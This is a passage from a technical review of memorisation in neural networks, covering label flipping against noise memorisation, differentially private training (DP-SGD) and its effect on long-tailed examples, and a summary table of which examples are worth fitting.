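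Under ordinary training, the network's response to an example's private noise grows faster than its response to the signal, by a factof about $1/(n\,\text{SNR}^2)$. The network fits every example through its noise, the gradients vanish, and its response to the signal stops growing while it is still tiny. Flipping labels with probability $p$ keeps the gradients from vanishing. Once the network is confident about an example, an unflipped label barely changes the weights, but a flipped label causes a large update in the opposite direction. These updates balance when the network gives the true label a probability of $1-p$, which is 0.9 for $p = 0.1$. Memorisation stalls at that point, but the response to the signal keeps growing because it gets updates from all the examples, most of which have unflipped labels.

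Flipping gives the same input conflicting labels, so the average training loss on the flipped labels cannot go below the entropy of the flips. With $p = 0.1$ this minimum is 0.325, however large the network is. But a network that gives each true label a probability of 0.9 still classifies every example correctly.

Huang and colleagues tested this with 200 training examples, 2,000 dimensions, $p = 0.1$ and 2,000 steps. With ordinary gradient descent, the training loss fell almost to zero but the network generalised poorly. With flipping, the loss oscillated around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. Here $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ is 1.6 and $d$ is far below $n^2 = 40{,}000$, so the method worked outside the conditions of the theorem. Across runs with 100 to 700 examples and an SNR of 0.03 to 0.10, flipping gave perfect test accuracy over a broader range of settings than ordinary training. Flipping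 also helped an image network (VGG-16) on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the advantage grew as the researchers added more noise to the images.

The data has two classes with one signal each, so the result does not show what flipping would do to rare groups. The flips also differ from ordinary label noise because they change at every step. A wrong label in a dataset stays the same on every pass, so a network can memorise it.

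### Private training and the tail

Differentially private training limits memorisation to protect the people whose records are in the data. It guarantees that changing one record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^\epsilon$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update.

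If we ignore $\delta$, differential privacy caps Feldman's memorisation score at $(e^\epsilon-1)/(e^\epsilon+1)$. The cap of 0.5 in Feldman's Zipf example corresponds to $\epsilon \approx 1.1$. At $\epsilon = 8$, a common choice in experiments, the cap is 0.9993. This barely restricts memorisation, so any loss of accuracy on rare examples at that setting must come from gradient clipping and the added noise.

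*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses DP-SGD in Xu and Chen's model, where the noise patches carry information about the class. Its bounds on test error get worse as the privacy noise grows, and the bound for long-tailed inputs gets worse faster. If the signal and the noise patches have similar strength, $d = 1{,}000$, and the bounds have a 1% chance of failure, the main privacy-noise term is about 32 for long-tailed inputs and 3.3 for all inputs, in the same units. The terms differ because a random vector added to the weights overlaps little with one fixed signal direction, but a noise patch can point in any of many directions.

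These are upper bounds, and a higher upper bound doesn't prove a higher error. Their result on training loss is also an upper bound, and it includes a term that does not shrink with more training. They call this term irreducible, but an upper bound that stays positive doesn't prove that the loss does. The analysis also assumes that the model's loss is above some constant on every input.

The experiments are better evidence. All the private runs used $\epsilon = 8$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a maximum gradient length of 1 and 20 passes through the data. The synthetic data had 5 classes, 1,000 dimensions and 500 training examples. With a weak signal, ordinary training learned the signal and the noise patches to a similar degree. Under DP-SGD, the weights' overlap with the noise patches fell far below their overlap with the signal and even became negative. Private training was nearly as accurate as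 possible when the signal was strong, but its accuracy fell sharply when the signal was weak, even if the noise patches were very informative about the class.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues ranked test images by how much each one adds to the variation within its class, and treated the highest-ranked as long-tailed. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, but private networks were clearly less accurate on the atypical ones. The ranking measures how atypical an image is, not whether it belongs to a rare group.

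Private training does not always hurt. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Shi and others, in which private gradient descent generalises better than ordinary gradient descent if the signal-to-noise ratio is not too low. That theorem concerns two classes without class-specific noise, so the network loses only noise that would not help it classify inputs. In the long-tailed model, private training removes information that the network uses to classify unusual inputs.

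### Which examples are worth fitting

| Kind of example | Does fitting it help? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, in a dense group | No. It is harmless if the network stores the error in features that new inputs lack, and harmful if it distorts the common rule | Sakamoto and Sato (harmless), Boursier and Flammarion (harmful) |
| Atypical singleton with a correct label | Yes, by about $\tau_1$, if the label carries over to the rest of its group | Feldman |
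| Outlier whose group will not recur | Hardly, but a learner that doesn't know the frequencies cannot tell it from a useful singleton | Feldman |
| Minority example that contradicts a spurious feature | Only if the network fits it through the core feature. Memorising its noise leaves the wrong rule in place | Bayat and colleagues |
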